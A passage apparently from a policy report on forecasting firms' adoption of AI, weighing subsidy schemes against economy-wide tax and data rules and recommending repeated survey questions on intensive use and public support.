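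Changes to taxes and rules that reach every firm, such as data law, probably deserve more of a forecaster's attention than AI vouchers do. Britain's equipment allowance delayed the adoption of cloud services by a little over a year, which is longer than the lead that a scheme supporting 15% of firms would produce in the table above.

Forecasts should use separate curves for any use of AI and for intensive use, and the curve for intensive use needs better data. Italy has published only one figure for intensive use, and a curve needs at least two. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), a new UK government survey, covers the share of staff who use AI, how often they use it and how much firms spend on it. Repeating those questions every year, and asking each firm whether it had received public support, would show whether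 subsidised firms move beyond occasional use faster than other firms.
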